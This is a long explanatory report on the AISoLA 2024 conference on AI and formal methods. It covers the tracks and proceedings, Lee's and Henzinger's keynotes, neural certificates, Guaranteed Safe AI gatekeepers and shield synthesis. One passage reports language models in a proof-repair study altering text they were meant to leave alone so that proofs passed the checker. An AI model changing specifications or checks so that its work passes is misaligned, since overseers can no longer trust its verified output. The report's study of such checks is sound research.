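# AISoLA 2024: the second conference on Bridging the Gap between AI and Reality

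## The conference, its programme and its proceedings

AISoLA 2024 was the second conference in the series "Bridging the Gap between AI and Reality". It took place from 30 October to 3 November 2024 at the Aldemar Knossos Royal resort on Crete. Bernhard Steffen, a computer scientist at TU Dortmund in Germany, was both symposium chair and programme chair. According to the AISoLA website, the organisers wanted computer scientists to discuss the opportunities and risks of recent advances in AI with researchers from philosophy, psychology, law, education, economics and social studies. They also wanted the programme to clarify the nature of modern AI systems, "ways to contain them" and their effect on society. The motto on AISoLA's *Programme* page is that "AI is not quite ready for practice" and that practice is not quite ready for AI.

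The conference is an offshoot of ISoLA, the International Symposium on Leveraging Applications of Formal Methods, Verification and Validation, which dates from 2004. ISoLA is a technical meeting about rigorous tools for building and checking software. AISoLA began in 2023 as what Steffen (2025), in *Bridging the Gap Between AI and Reality*, calls its "AI-themed sibling". In 2024 the two shared a resort and a website. ISoLA ran from 27 to 31 October, overlapping with AISoLA for two days. Tiziana Margaria of Lero, the Irish software research centre, chaired ISoLA, and Steffen was its programme chair. AISoLA's registration page listed an early academic rate of €580 for either conference and €970 for both. A training school, STRESS (the International School on Tool-based Rigorous Engineering of Software Systems), preceded both conferences, from 22 to 25 October.

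### Models, specifications and proofs

Much of the programme came from formal methods, the branch of computer science that reasons about systems as mathematical objects. Its central activity is formal verification, which means proving that a mathematical model of a system and its surroundings satisfies a stated property. The property comes from a specification, which states precisely what the system must or must not do.

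A model of a railway level crossing, for example, lists the possible states (the gate is up or down, the train is far off, approaching or on the crossing) and the moves from each state to the next. The specification, written in a formal language, is that the gate is down whenever a train is on the crossing. A model checker is a program that explores every state the model can reach. It either reports that the specification always holds or returns a counterexample, a sequence of steps that ends with a train on the crossing and the gate up. Theorem proving reaches the same kind of result by logical deduction. Runtime verification, which the organisers of AISoLA's health care track also count among formal methods, checks the system while it runs.

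A proof of this kind applies only to the model. If a real gate can jam but the model doesn't include that possibility, the crossing can be dangerous even though the proof is valid. The specification can also be at fault, because a gate that never opens satisfies the sentence above. Both problems get worse when the system is a car in city traffic, because nobody has a complete description of the city. The organisers of a 2024 track on models for autonomous systems call well-defined models and specifications "the bottleneck of rigorous analysis techniques in practice", since they are often out of date or do not exist. They also warn that "model" has different meanings in psychology, computer science and the study of human-computer interaction. In machine learning, the word usually means the trained neural network, which is only one of the things that the model in a verification problem has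 to describe.

### The keynotes

AISoLA's *Keynote Speakers* page, which the two conferences shared, lists four keynotes. Edward A. Lee of UC Berkeley argued that certainty and intelligence may be incompatible. Thomas Henzinger of IST Austria proposed neural networks as checkable evidence that a controller is correct. Ina Schieferdecker of TU Berlin presented a star system for reporting how sustainable AI systems are. The page does not assign the talks to either conference, though only Lee's and Schieferdecker's became papers in the AISoLA proceedings.

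The fourth speaker, Christel Baier of TU Dresden, talked about what a verification result explains. In her abstract, she credits the early success of model checking to two features. It runs automatically once somebody has produced the model and the specification, and it can supply a counterexample when the model violates the specification. She objects that a counterexample is a single violating execution and gives little insight into what causes the violation.

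In the level crossing example, suppose the model checker returns a run of thirty steps, including a lamp test, a radio check, one train leaving and a second train arriving while the gate is still rising. Nothing in the trace marks which steps mattered. An engineer might block this particular sequence and leave the fault in place, because many other sequences lead to the same collision. Calling the second train's early arrival a cause means claiming that the gate would have been down if the train had come later and everything else had stayed the same. Testing that claim requires examining other runs of the model, because the trace records only one.

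Baier uses the word "explication" for any mathematical concept that helps explain why the model checker gave the answer it did. Counterexamples are the first examples, and she asks for crisper ones, both for properties that hold and for those that fail. When a property holds, the model checker answers "yes" without a trace, so the engineer learns even less than from a counterexample about what the safety of the design depends on. Her talk surveyed techniques that use formal definitions of causality and responsibility to produce such explications. They apply to transition systems, which consist of states and moves like the crossing, and to Markovian models, in which the moves have probabilities.

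These techniques are useful for AI, but they apply rather late in the process. They explain a verdict about a model, so someone must already have written a model and a specification for the learned system. The autonomous-systems organisers identify that step as the bottleneck.

### The tracks, and what changed from 2023

A track at AISoLA is a themed series of talks and papers with its own organisers. Five of the nine tracks in 2024 were mainly about checking machines that learn or act on their own. Verification and Learning for Assured Autonomy covered robots, vehicles and other physical systems with learned components. Statistical Model Checking was about simulating a model many times and estimating from the results how likely it is to satisfy a property. Models for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems brought in psychologists to study how a machine's trustworthiness relates to the trust people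 place in it. The organisers of Safe Autonomous Vehicles asked for work on AI-based driving, including newer systems that interpret traffic scenes and commands from video and natural language. Verification for Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence covered systems that combine neural networks with logical rules, and its organisers also collected benchmark problems for two competitions between verification tools.

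The organisers of the AI Assisted Programming track wanted to know how to check code written by language models, which comes with no guarantee that it is correct, and whether language models could help with the checking. They were worried about automation bias, the human tendency to rely too much on suggestions from a computer. Responsible and Trusted AI was the track for philosophers, lawyers and psychologists, with topics such as human oversight, civil liability and compliance with the EU's AI Act.

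Two tracks covered areas of application. The health care track's organisers held that medicine is safety-critical and therefore needs formal methods, while the use of AI in such domains is "still not fully understood". Their topics ranged from hospital workflows to patient consent. The Digital Humanities track, the furthest of the nine from AI safety, covered transcribing, preserving and linking historical documents.

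There was also a doctoral symposium, where master's and PhD students presented their projects. It had been part of ISoLA since 2014, and Jörges, Saay and Smyth (2025) write in *Preface* that they opened it to AISoLA participants in 2024.

| Track in 2024 | Organisers | Nearest track in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Assisted Programming | Wolfgang Ahrendt, Bernhard Aichernig, Klaus Havelund | AI-Assisted Programming |
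| Digital Humanities | Ciara Breathnach, Tiziana Margaria | Digital Humanities |
| Health Care – Approaches Using Formal Methods and AI | Martin Leucker, Violet Ka I Pun | Health Care |
| Models for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems | Ellen Enkel, Nils Jansen, Mohammad Reza Mousavi, Kristin Yvonne Rozier | None |
| Responsible and Trusted AI | Kevin Baum, Thorsten Helfer, Markus Langer, Eva Schmidt, Andreas Sesing-Wagenpfeil | Responsible and Trustworthy AI |
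| Safe Autonomous Vehicles | Falk Howar, Hardi Hungar | Safe AI in the Automotive Domain |
| Statistical Model Checking | Kim Larsen, Jan Kretinsky, Sudeep Kanav | Verification Meets Learning and Statistics (in part) |
| Verification and Learning for Assured Autonomy | Devdatt Dubhashi, Raúl Pardo, Gerardo Schneider, Hazem Torfah | None |
| Verification for Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence | Taylor Johnson, Daniel Neider | Safety Verification of DNNs (deep neural networks) |

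The 2023 programme was broader. Steffen lists five keynotes, two special sessions and twelve tracks. Moshe Vardi spoke on technology and democracy, Nele McElvany on education, David Harel on Turing-inspired testing, Matthias Fey on graph neural networks, and Lee on explanations and rationality. Lee was the only one of the five who gave a keynote again in 2024. One special session was also on democracy, and the other was on the impact of AI on academic research.

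Five of the twelve earlier tracks did not return in 2024: Democracy in the Digital Era, Digital Humanism, AI-Supported Publishing, The Nature of AI-Based Systems (Steffen's own) and R@ISE ("Research at ISE"). R@ISE seems to have moved to ISoLA, since *iSoLA/ AiSoLA 2024*, a report by EasyConferences, which handled registration, lists Research at ISE among ISoLA's topics that year. The two new tracks were on assured autonomy and models for trustworthy autonomous systems.

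Some tracks continued from the 2023 conference. The organisers of the responsible AI track cite the "successful introduction" of a similar track in 2023. In *AI Assisted Programming*, Ahrendt, Aichernig and Havelund say their track was running for the second time. Johnson and Neider write that their 2023 track had "focused more on neural systems", so the neuro-symbolic track deliberately widened that focus.

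The origin of the statistical model checking track is less clear. Larsen and Kretinsky had both helped to run Verification Meets Learning and Statistics in 2023, and a third organiser of that track, Jansen, was an organiser of the models track in 2024, so the old track appears to have split. But the 2024 description does not mention the 2023 track, and instead traces statistical model checking back to ISoLA sessions in 2014, 2016 and 2018.

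The tracks on democracy and digital humanism were discontinued without any such explanation. ISoLA, which did not meet in 2023, shared the site in 2024 and may have drawn the programme towards engineering, though this is inferred from the calendar. Questions about society were mainly covered in the responsible AI track in 2024, whereas several tracks had covered them in 2023.

### The books

The organisers offered two ways to publish. "Mature" contributions went into on-site proceedings, with final versions due on 29 July 2024, three months before the conference. Authors who wanted to take the discussions on Crete into account could submit a full paper for a second volume by 9 January 2025. Both volumes have the same title as the conference and are in Springer's series Lecture Notes in Computer Science (LNCS).

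The on-site volume, Steffen's *Bridging the Gap Between AI and Reality* (2024), is LNCS 15217 and has 27 papers. Two are invited talks, four come from the responsible AI track, five from AI-assisted programming, eight from assured autonomy and eight from statistical model checking. Each track opens with an introduction by its organisers. Excluding these and the invited talks leaves 21 contributed papers. The bibliography site researchr lists all 27, while dblp's *2nd AISoLA 2024* lists 26, omitting the introduction to statistical model checking.

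Springer's description of the book lists all nine tracks as topics, but only four have papers in it. Such descriptions are generally unreliable. The description of the 2025 volume, Steffen's *Bridging the Gap Between AI and Reality* (2026), repeats the same list word for word, although five of the nine tracks did not run in 2025.

The second volume for 2024, *Bridging the Gap Between AI and Reality* (LNCS 16032; Steffen, 2026), is open access and runs to 282 pages, according to its library record. The directory entry for these selected papers lists five themes: AI-assisted programming, health care, responsible AI, statistical model checking and neuro-symbolic verification. A bookseller's table of contents lists fifteen titles without headings. Judging by their order and subject, three belong to programming, four to health care (including the track introduction), six to responsible AI and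 one to each of the other two themes. The responsible AI papers include a taxonomy of AI alignment, a paper on when to defer to an AI's judgement and two on trust between people and machines.

The two books emphasise different topics. Fourteen of the 21 contributed papers in the first are about assured autonomy or statistical model checking, and three are about responsible AI. In the second, the proportions are nearly reversed. Digital humanities, autonomous vehicles and models for trustworthy autonomous systems have no section in the first book and are not among the themes of the second. Even the tracks with many papers had more talks than published papers. *A track organized as part of AISOLA 2024*, from the IT University of Copenhagen, lists sixteen contributions on assured autonomy, seven of which are in LNCS 15217.

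Six papers from the doctoral symposium came out separately in 2025 as volume 84 of the journal ECEASST. The conference website also advertised a book, *Let's Talk AI – Interdisciplinarity is a Must*, edited by Barbara Steffen, Lee and Bernhard Steffen and due to appear as LNCS 15000.

AISoLA's *Proceedings* page for 2024 lists 27 "Additional Papers" that are actually from 2023, on subjects such as historical causes of death, regulatory sandboxes and the misperceptions of automated vehicles. The same 27 titles make up LNCS 14129, the post-proceedings of the first conference, for which Steffen wrote the preface in October 2024, just before the second conference opened. The on-site proceedings for 2023, *Bridging the Gap Between AI and Reality* (LNCS 14380), are a separate book in which Steffen collected another 27 papers.

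### Attendance and later editions

Attendance at AISoLA 2024 is uncertain. EasyConferences reports more than 300 participants from 31 countries, but that figure is for ISoLA and may not include people who came only for the AI conference. The report also gets a date wrong, saying that ISoLA ended on "November 31". Attendance in the years before and after suggests that AISoLA 2024 had fewer than 300 participants. Steffen counted over 150 in 2023, and EasyConferences' *AISoLA 2025* puts the third edition at more than 120, from 15 countries.

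The third edition took place on Rhodes from 1 to 5 November 2025. Steffen's preface to the 2025 volume, LNCS 16220, lists three keynotes and nine tracks. The volume has 14 papers, and most of the rest are due in post-proceedings. Lee spoke for the third year running, this time on whether embodied AI will become sentient. Maximilian Kiener's talk was "Deep Ethics", and Alvaro Velasquez argued for neuro-symbolic AI as a way to generalise beyond the training data.

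Neither of the two tracks introduced in 2024 continued as a separate track. The four others that continued covered programming, responsible AI, digital humanities and, under a new name, health care. Formal Methods for Intersymbolic AI was among the new tracks that joined them. Its organisers trace it, on AISoLA's *Tracks* page, to a talk at ISoLA 2024 on Crete in which André Platzer called for a field that would join rule-based and data-driven AI.

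For 2026 the organisers moved to the island of Kos and scheduled the two conferences together again, with ISoLA on 24 to 28 October and AISoLA on 27 to 31 October. The number of AISoLA tracks fell to six. Only programming and responsible AI have had a track at all four editions. The new tracks include one on robust generative AI for robots, cars and industrial automation, and one on "agentic enterprises", companies that let AI systems make decisions and coordinate work. The organisers of the responsible AI track asked for early experience with the EU AI Act, now that firms had begun working to comply with it. The programming track's description now mentions coding agents and notes that language models "have improved considerably in short time", but it repeats the 2024 warning that they do not guarantee correct, safe or secure code.

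## Can an intelligent system be proved safe?

Two of the keynotes on Crete, Edward Lee's and Thomas Henzinger's, gave nearly opposite answers to this question.

### Lee's argument from Bayes' rule

Lee's talk, which AISoLA lists as "Certainty vs. Intelligence", is about machines such as driverless cars. In one of his examples, from San Francisco in October 2023, a separate collision threw a pedestrian in front of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi braked hard, but the pedestrian ended up underneath it. The taxi then moved out of traffic, dragging the pedestrian about 20 feet. People want proof that a car will never do this, and they also want it to behave sensibly in situations its designers did not foresee. Lee thinks these demands may be incompatible.

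His argument has four premises:

1. Being certain of a statement means giving it a probability of 1, and being certain that it is false means giving it a probability of 0.
2. Under Bayes' rule, no observation can change a probability of 0 or 1.
3. Learning consists of changing probabilities in response to observations.
4. Intelligence requires learning, because nobody can know in advance everything that will happen.

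He concludes that certainty excludes intelligence. Premise 2 is simple algebra. Lee (2024), in *Certainty or Intelligence*, the slides of a talk he gave that April, takes S to be the statement "The car will stay in the lane" and O to be an observation of the car's path. Bayes' rule is then:

P(S | O) = P(O | S) × P(S) / P(O)

If P(S) is 0, the right-hand side is 0 whatever the car does. If P(S) is 1, P(O | S) equals P(O), so they cancel and the result is still 1. Likewise, engineers who were certain that no pedestrian could fit under the taxi would have had to disregard a sensor that detected one there.

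The algebra is correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. Being certain of one statement only prevents learning about that statement. A car can have a fixed rule to brake for obstacles and still learn what obstacles look like. The engineers are also the ones who are certain, while the car does the learning. Lee's partial answer is that a car that learns on the road keeps changing, so a proof about last month's software may not cover this month's. Engineers would have to repeat the proof after each update or restrict the car's actions regardless of what it learns. In his slides, Lee proposes such restrictions and compares them to flight-envelope protection, which limits what a pilot can make an aircraft do.

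More importantly, a safety proof doesn't give a crash a probability of 0. It does so only on the condition that the model is right. Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Engineers prove that a car cannot crash if their model is right. They think there is a 1% chance that the model is wrong, and that the risk of a crash would then be 10%. The total risk is 0.01 × 0.10, or 0.1%. The car then records an anomaly that would have a probability of 0.001 if the model were right and 0.5 if it were wrong. By Bayes' rule:

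P(model wrong | anomaly) = (0.5 × 0.01) / (0.5 × 0.01 + 0.001 × 0.99) ≈ 0.83

If the crash risk under a wrong model stays at 10%, the total risk rises to about 8%. The proof is still valid, but the engineers have learned a lot. Nobody has to be certain of their model, and Lee's Bayesian argument only works against people who are.

### Models and the origin of logic

Lee's objection about models is much stronger. He distinguishes engineering models, which people build physical things to match, from scientific models, which have to match the things they describe. A program is an engineering model, and chip makers are very good at building hardware that does what programs specify. A model of a city street is a scientific model, and because nobody can make the street match it, it will always be approximate and incomplete.

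The arithmetic in the illustration above is easy once the engineers have the 1%, the 10% and the 0.5, but there is no obvious way to find those numbers for a real street. To estimate how probable an anomaly would be under a wrong model, they need some idea of how the model might be wrong.

Lee also claims, more radically, that logic and mathematics are products of intelligence and not its foundations. He points out that even the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, can distinguish sensations caused by its own movements from those that come from outside. He takes this as a primitive form of prediction. Language models learned to do arithmetic and algebra by predicting text, without using the computer's own arithmetic to work out the answers. Lee infers that logic and mathematics are inventions that survived because they helped with prediction, and that their certainty "cannot be about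 systems that exhibit intelligence".

This seems to be a mistake, even if he is right about the history, because a tool's origin doesn't determine what it applies to. A trained neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations, and a theorem about its outputs is true whether or not the network is intelligent. The practical question is whether anyone can prove useful theorems about networks as large as the ones people use.

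### How large a network can be verified?

Lee said in 2024 that formal methods could handle only very small neural networks and that expecting the gap to close seemed "delusional", but this assessment is now partly out of date.

A verifier for neural networks tries to prove that a property holds for every input in some region. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) explain that the usual method is to calculate bounds on the possible values layer by layer. The simplest bounds, intervals, can be loose. Suppose x₁ and x₂ both lie between −1 and 1. Then x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ each lie between −2 and 2, so interval arithmetic puts their sum between −4 and 4. But the sum is 2x₁, which lies between −2 and 2. Better methods track such dependencies. If the bounds are still too loose, the verifier splits the problem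 into smaller cases, which can take exponentially long in the worst case. Memory is another obstacle, so Vorobyov and Ilyushin spread the network's weights over two graphics processors. They obtained a complete proof for one property of a ResNet, a fairly deep image classifier.

Eight teams took part in the annual competition between neural network verifiers in 2025, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). Eleven took part in 2026, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). The 2026 benchmarks include VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. They also include two small vision transformers, proposed by the team behind one of the competing verifiers. The transformers' architecture is closer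 to that of language models, but they have only two or three layers and classify about 60% of test images correctly.

The properties are also modest. Most of the image benchmarks concern local robustness, meaning that the network's answer stays the same when somebody slightly alters a particular image. For the vision transformers, the permitted change is 1/255 of the brightness range per pixel. A proof for one image does not carry over to the next. Many verifiers also model the network with exact numbers, while the running network rounds them, so there is a gap between model and reality even inside the computer. Ladner and colleagues tightened the rules for counterexamples in 2026 for this reason, but they accept that borderline cases can still depend on how the software does its arithmetic.

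Lee's pessimism is better justified for language models. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that the number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ texts of ten tokens, and a verifier that treats the network as a black box may have to try them all. Verifiers therefore need inputs with structure they can exploit. Images have such structure, since a small change in brightness gives a similar image, but *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) notes that word sequences have no such convenient neighbourhoods of similar inputs and that exact methods are intractable for deep transformers. It analyses the smaller classifiers that screen a language model's inputs and outputs. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) seeks a weaker guarantee, a provable limit on how often a rare bad output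 occurs.

### Henzinger's neural certificates

Henzinger works on a different problem, where the neural network is a small controller and the property to be proved concerns how the whole system behaves over time. He wants the controller to come with a certificate, a mathematical object that a program can check to prove that the system has the property. In the abstract of his talk, he proposes using neural networks for both the controller and the certificate.

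The simplest certificate for safety is a barrier function. This is a function B that gives each state of the system a number and meets three conditions:

- B is zero or negative in every starting state.
- B is positive in every unsafe state.
- If B is zero or negative in one state, it is also zero or negative in the next.

The value of B then starts at or below zero and can never rise above it, so the system can never reach an unsafe state. For example, suppose a system's state is a single number x, and its next state is x′ = 0.5x. It starts somewhere with |x| ≤ 1, and states with |x| ≥ 2 are unsafe. One candidate is B(x) = x² − 1. In the starting states x² is at most 1, so B is at most 0. In the unsafe states x² is at least 4, so B is at least 3. If x² ≤ 1, then B(0.5x) = 0.25x² − 1, which is at most −0.75. All three conditions hold, which proves without simulation that the system is safe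 forever.

Real systems are noisy. A gust of wind might push a drone across any barrier, so engineers can usually prove only that this is improbable. For that they can use a supermartingale, a quantity that may rise on a particular step but doesn't rise on average from one step to the next. *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2022) uses supermartingales to certify that, with probability at least p, a system will reach a target while avoiding unsafe states. Henzinger is a co-author, and the ETAPS page for his 2023 talk, *Thomas A. Henzinger*, lists the paper as one of the two behind this work.

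The certificate is a function V that is never negative, is at most 1 in the starting states and is at least 1/(1 − p) in the unsafe ones. For p = 0.9, that last bound is 10. Until the system reaches the target, V must fall on average by at least some fixed amount at each step, as long as it is no higher than 10. The proof resembles a fact about gambling. A gambler who starts with one euro, cannot borrow and plays games that are never in their favour has at most a one in ten chance of ever holding ten euros. Likewise, V has at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 10, and the system can't enter an unsafe state unless it does. Because V keeps falling on average but can't go below zero, the system must eventually reach the target unless V reaches 10 first.

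Finding such a function by hand is hard, so Žikelić and colleagues train it in a loop. A learner trains two neural networks, the controller and V, with a penalty wherever V breaks one of the conditions. A verifier then tries to prove that V meets the conditions everywhere. It lays a grid over the state space, uses interval arithmetic to bound the networks' values, and requires V to fall by a little extra at each grid point to cover the states in between. If a check fails, the learner adds the failing states to its training examples and the verifier makes the grid finer. The loop ends only when the verifier succeeds or time runs out, so bad training can waste time but can't produce a false guarantee.

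They tried the method on three simulated tasks with a limit of three hours. It guaranteed success with probability 93.3% for a simple two-dimensional system, 92.1% for balancing a pendulum upright and 90.4% for steering past two obstacles. They also tested an adaptation of an earlier method, which considered safety only after proving that the system would reach the target. It guaranteed success with probability 83.4% for the two-dimensional system and 47.9% for the pendulum, and failed on the obstacle task.

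Another experiment started with poorly trained controllers. When the loop could not change the controllers, it found no certificate for any task. When it could also retrain them, it reached 96.7% for the two-dimensional system and 80.9% for the obstacle task, but still failed on the pendulum. A failure is hard to interpret, because the controller may be unsafe or the loop may not have found a certificate in time.

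This is a fairly good reply to Lee's claim that certainty means giving up learning, since the guarantee covers a learned controller. But the controller finishes learning before anyone uses it. If it kept learning, the verifier would have to check it again.

The grid is the main limitation. With 100 points for each variable, a system with two variables needs 10,000 points and one with six needs a trillion. The networks in the 2026 competition's neural-certificate benchmark have two to six inputs and at most about 4,000 parameters. *Neural Control with Certificates for Safe Autonomy* (Žikelić, 2025) lists scalability as work in progress. *Formal verification of neural certificates done dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) presents a method that avoids searching the whole space. It checks the certificate while the system runs, and only for the states just ahead. The loop also needs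 the equation that governs the system and the probability distribution of the noise, so it depends on the kind of model that Lee distrusts.

### Untrusted provers and trusted checkers

The method works because checking a certificate is "much simpler than finding one" (Giacobbe 2025, *Neural certificates*). Since the certificate is checked, nobody has to trust the learner that finds it. One paper on AI-assisted programming and proof in the first AISoLA volume divides the work the same way, with a language model as the untrusted producer.

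*Proof Repair Utilizing Large Language Models* (Tahat, Hardin and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of GPT-4 on proofs about Copland, a language for remote attestation, in which one computer gives another evidence about the state of its software. Researchers had already proved properties of Copland in Coq, a program that checks every step of a formal proof, but such proofs tend to break when somebody changes the definitions they rely on. Tahat and colleagues had GPT-4 write proofs, ran them through Coq and returned the error messages, with hints from a human, until Coq accepted them. GPT-4 succeeded on just over 60% of the proofs at the first attempt, 90% after one more prompt and 97% within three attempts. Some proofs had as many as 50 steps. People had already proved these results, so the test doesn't show how GPT-4 would do on statements that might be false.

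Tahat's talk abstract, *Metrics for Large Language Model-Generated Proofs in a High-Assurance Application Domain*, calls the theorem prover a "foolproof" detector of hallucinations. That is true of errors in the proof, but the prover doesn't check whether the statement being proved is the intended one. Woodcock, Leite and colleagues (2026), in *CAPRI*, had language models repair proofs for Isabelle, a similar checker. Isabelle accepted 144 of the results, but in six of them the language model had changed text that it was supposed to leave alone. All six came from set-ups in which it could edit the whole file. When it could edit only the body of the proof, it made no such changes and repaired 29 of 36 proofs, compared with 31 in the corresponding set-up with full access. So a person or another program has to prevent the system that writes the proof from changing the specification.

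AI has become far better at finding proofs since 2024, and in 2026 proof checkers accepted AI-written proofs of major open problems in mathematics. The verifier's side of the work now looks much less difficult. This progress doesn't help much with the model, because those problems were already stated precisely, while a claim like "this car will not hurt anyone" still has to be made precise.

### Guaranteed safe AI

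*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a research programme that aims to extend this kind of assurance to AI in general. It defines a guaranteed safe AI system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee that comes from three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings, including what the designers are unsure about. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

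The paper came out in May 2024, and neither keynote abstract mentions it, but its terms can be applied to Žikelić and colleagues' experiments. The world model is the system's equation, including its noise. The specification is the target, the unsafe states and the probability p. The verifier is the program that checks the grid. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from 0 to 10, and this one would be at level 9, a sound bound on the probability of failure. The worlds in the experiments are simple, and Lee's main objection is that nobody can model a complex one well enough. Žikelić evidently sees a connection, since the last of his 2025 slides includes the words "towards guaranteed safe AI".

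Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate the objection that the world is too complex and give three replies. One is that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a policy that is provably safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. The argument is sound, but the guarantee weakens quickly. With ε = 0.001, it is 90% after 100 steps and 37% after 1,000. A controller making ten decisions a second would reach 1,000 steps in under two minutes.

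Another reply is that an AI able to carry out dangerous plans reliably would need an accurate understanding of the world, so accurate world models must be possible. That may be true, but the AI's understanding could be inside a neural network that nobody can audit. The best of the three replies is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

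Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that the model has to be accurate but not exact. For example, it could predict only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, not what the temperature will be. Such a model, called a sound overapproximation, allows for everything that could really happen and possibly more. In the comments, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who had declined to co-author the original paper, called the programme "vaporware" and said it was "risible" to claim that such models could be both sound and informative outside closed, well-understood domains. Another commenter asked what a sound overapproximation of human psychology would look like.

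This is probably the crux. A model that allows pedestrians to do anything at any moment is sound and easy to write, but under it a car can hardly ever move. A more informative model rules out some behaviour, so it may be wrong. Hatfield-Dodds is less convincing when he says that a real guarantee would make runtime monitoring pointless. The guarantee depends on the model, and engineers monitor the system to find out when the model has failed, as with the anomaly in the illustration above.

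Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the paper, replied with a narrower proposal. He agreed that directly verifying networks such as transformers is unlikely to be practical, but suggested that the AI submit a proof with each solution, which a simple "gatekeeper" would check before letting the solution affect the world. His example is a machine that makes DNA. A biosafety board would list the permitted sequences and the gatekeeper would block all others, so nobody would have to model which sequences are dangerous to people. Moving the hardest judgement from the model to the board seems sensible, but it only works for tasks where somebody can write such a list.

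The programme is now a recognised part of safety research, but it has not yet been convincingly demonstrated in an open-ended setting. Another commenter thought it unfair to call it "vaporware" less than a year after the paper, since ARIA (the British research agency where Dalrymple works) and others were already funding projects to test the idea. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes guaranteed safety by design among its research areas, but says that world models with formal guarantees "remain challenging to construct". Near-term uses are more likely where people control most of the surroundings. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest translating old software into safer languages, building computers that provably refuse a login without the right credentials, and making chips that work only in permitted locations.

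## Runtime checks and statistical evidence for learned systems

In *Verification and Learning for Assured Autonomy*, their introduction to the track of the same name, Pardo Jimenez, Dubhashi and colleagues describe a gap between the learned components in today's robots and vehicles and the safety guarantees available for them. Papers in this track and the statistical model checking track try to narrow the gap without proving anything about the neural network itself. They use shields to block dangerous actions, runtime monitors to raise alarms, and statistical model checking to estimate how often a system fails.

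### Shields

A shield sits between a learned controller and the machine it controls. At each step, it limits the controller to actions after which safety can still be maintained.

Suppose a car is driving straight at a wall. Its state is its distance from the wall in metres and its speed in metres per step. At each step it can slow down by one, keep its speed or speed up by one. At 2 metres and speed 3, even braking takes it into the wall, so the algorithm that builds the shield removes that state. At 5 metres and speed 4, the car can avoid an immediate crash only by braking, which takes it to 2 metres and speed 3. The algorithm has already removed that state, so it removes this one too. It continues until a pass removes nothing. At 7 metres and speed 4, the car can still stop in time if it brakes at once, so the shield allows only braking.

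Real distances and speeds vary continuously, so the number of states is infinite. *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2024) therefore divides the state space into a grid of cells. The algorithm starts with the cells that contain only safe states. It then repeatedly removes cells that have no action guaranteed to lead from every point in the cell to a remaining cell. When no more cells can be removed, the shield allows exactly the actions that have this guarantee.

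A shield's guarantee holds however the controller behind it works, even if that controller is still learning. Each of Henzinger's certificates covers only one finished controller.

### Choosing better coordinates

Using a grid can make the algorithm reject safe states, because one unsafe point can rule out a whole cell. Brorholt and colleagues give the example of a system whose state circles a round obstacle, so a state that starts clear of the obstacle never hits it. But on a grid of squares one unit wide, some squares near the obstacle contain a point that moves into a square overlapping the obstacle. The algorithm removes those squares, then the squares that lead to them, until none is left.

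Smaller squares can help, but they soon require too much computation. Brorholt and colleagues instead describe each state by its angle and its distance from the centre. The distance never changes, so a cell leads only to cells at the same distance. The algorithm removes the cells that overlap the obstacle and then stops. To find where a cell leads, the program converts it to the original coordinates, applies the equations of motion and converts the result back. Brorholt and colleagues prove that a shield built this way is also safe in the original coordinates.

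The experiments tested the idea on three simulated systems. In the first, a satellite has to collect targets while circling among several obstacles. In the bouncing-ball task, a player has to keep a ball bouncing with as few hits as possible. In the cart-pole task, a moving cart has to keep a pole upright.

| System | New coordinates | Cells, old and new | Computing time, old and new |
|---|---|---|---|
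| Satellite | Angle and distance from the centre | 176,400 and 27,300 | 2 min 41 s and 10 s |
| Bouncing ball | Mechanical energy and velocity | 520,000 and 650 | 19 min and 1.3 s |
| Cart-pole | Angle and adjusted angular velocity | 900 and 400 | 0.51 s and 0.24 s |

For the ball, the useful quantity is its mechanical energy, mgp + ½mv², where m is the mass, g is gravity, p is the height and v is the velocity. This stays constant while the ball is in free flight. The shield needs a second coordinate because the player can hit the ball only when it is at least 4 metres up. Energy and velocity together determine the height. When energy and height were used instead, a rising ball and a falling ball could have the same coordinates, since v² is the same for both, and the algorithm removed every cell.

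Brorholt and colleagues knew of no such constant for the cart-pole. They ran the removal for only three steps on a coarse grid, fitted a curve to the middle of the remaining region, and measured angular velocity from that curve. This case is more interesting to engineers who also lack such a constant for their system, but the method saved the least here.

Only the ball achieved the savings of "several orders of magnitude" claimed in the abstract. The satellite needed about a sixth as many cells, and the cart-pole a little under half as many. The comparison is rough because the researchers chose the grid sizes by eye so that the old and new shields would look similar.

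A more precise shield also interferes less with the controller. Satellite controllers trained in the original coordinates scored 1.12 without a shield, 0.79 with the old shield and 1.50 with the new one. The old shield had kept the controller out of a large safe area around the central obstacle.

### What the shield's guarantee assumes

The safety theorem assumes that the equations of motion include everything the system might do next and that the system starts in one of the remaining cells. The shield must also receive the system's true state. Even then, the guarantee covers only the moments when the controller acts, so a satellite could in principle hit an obstacle between two checks.

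The theorem also doesn't strictly cover the shields produced in the experiments. To find out where a cell leads, the program simulates only a sample of the points in it, and a sample can miss a rare path into danger. The program uses sampling because calculating the outcome for every point is slow. For the ball, the exact calculation took 41 hours in earlier work, compared with 19 minutes for sampling.

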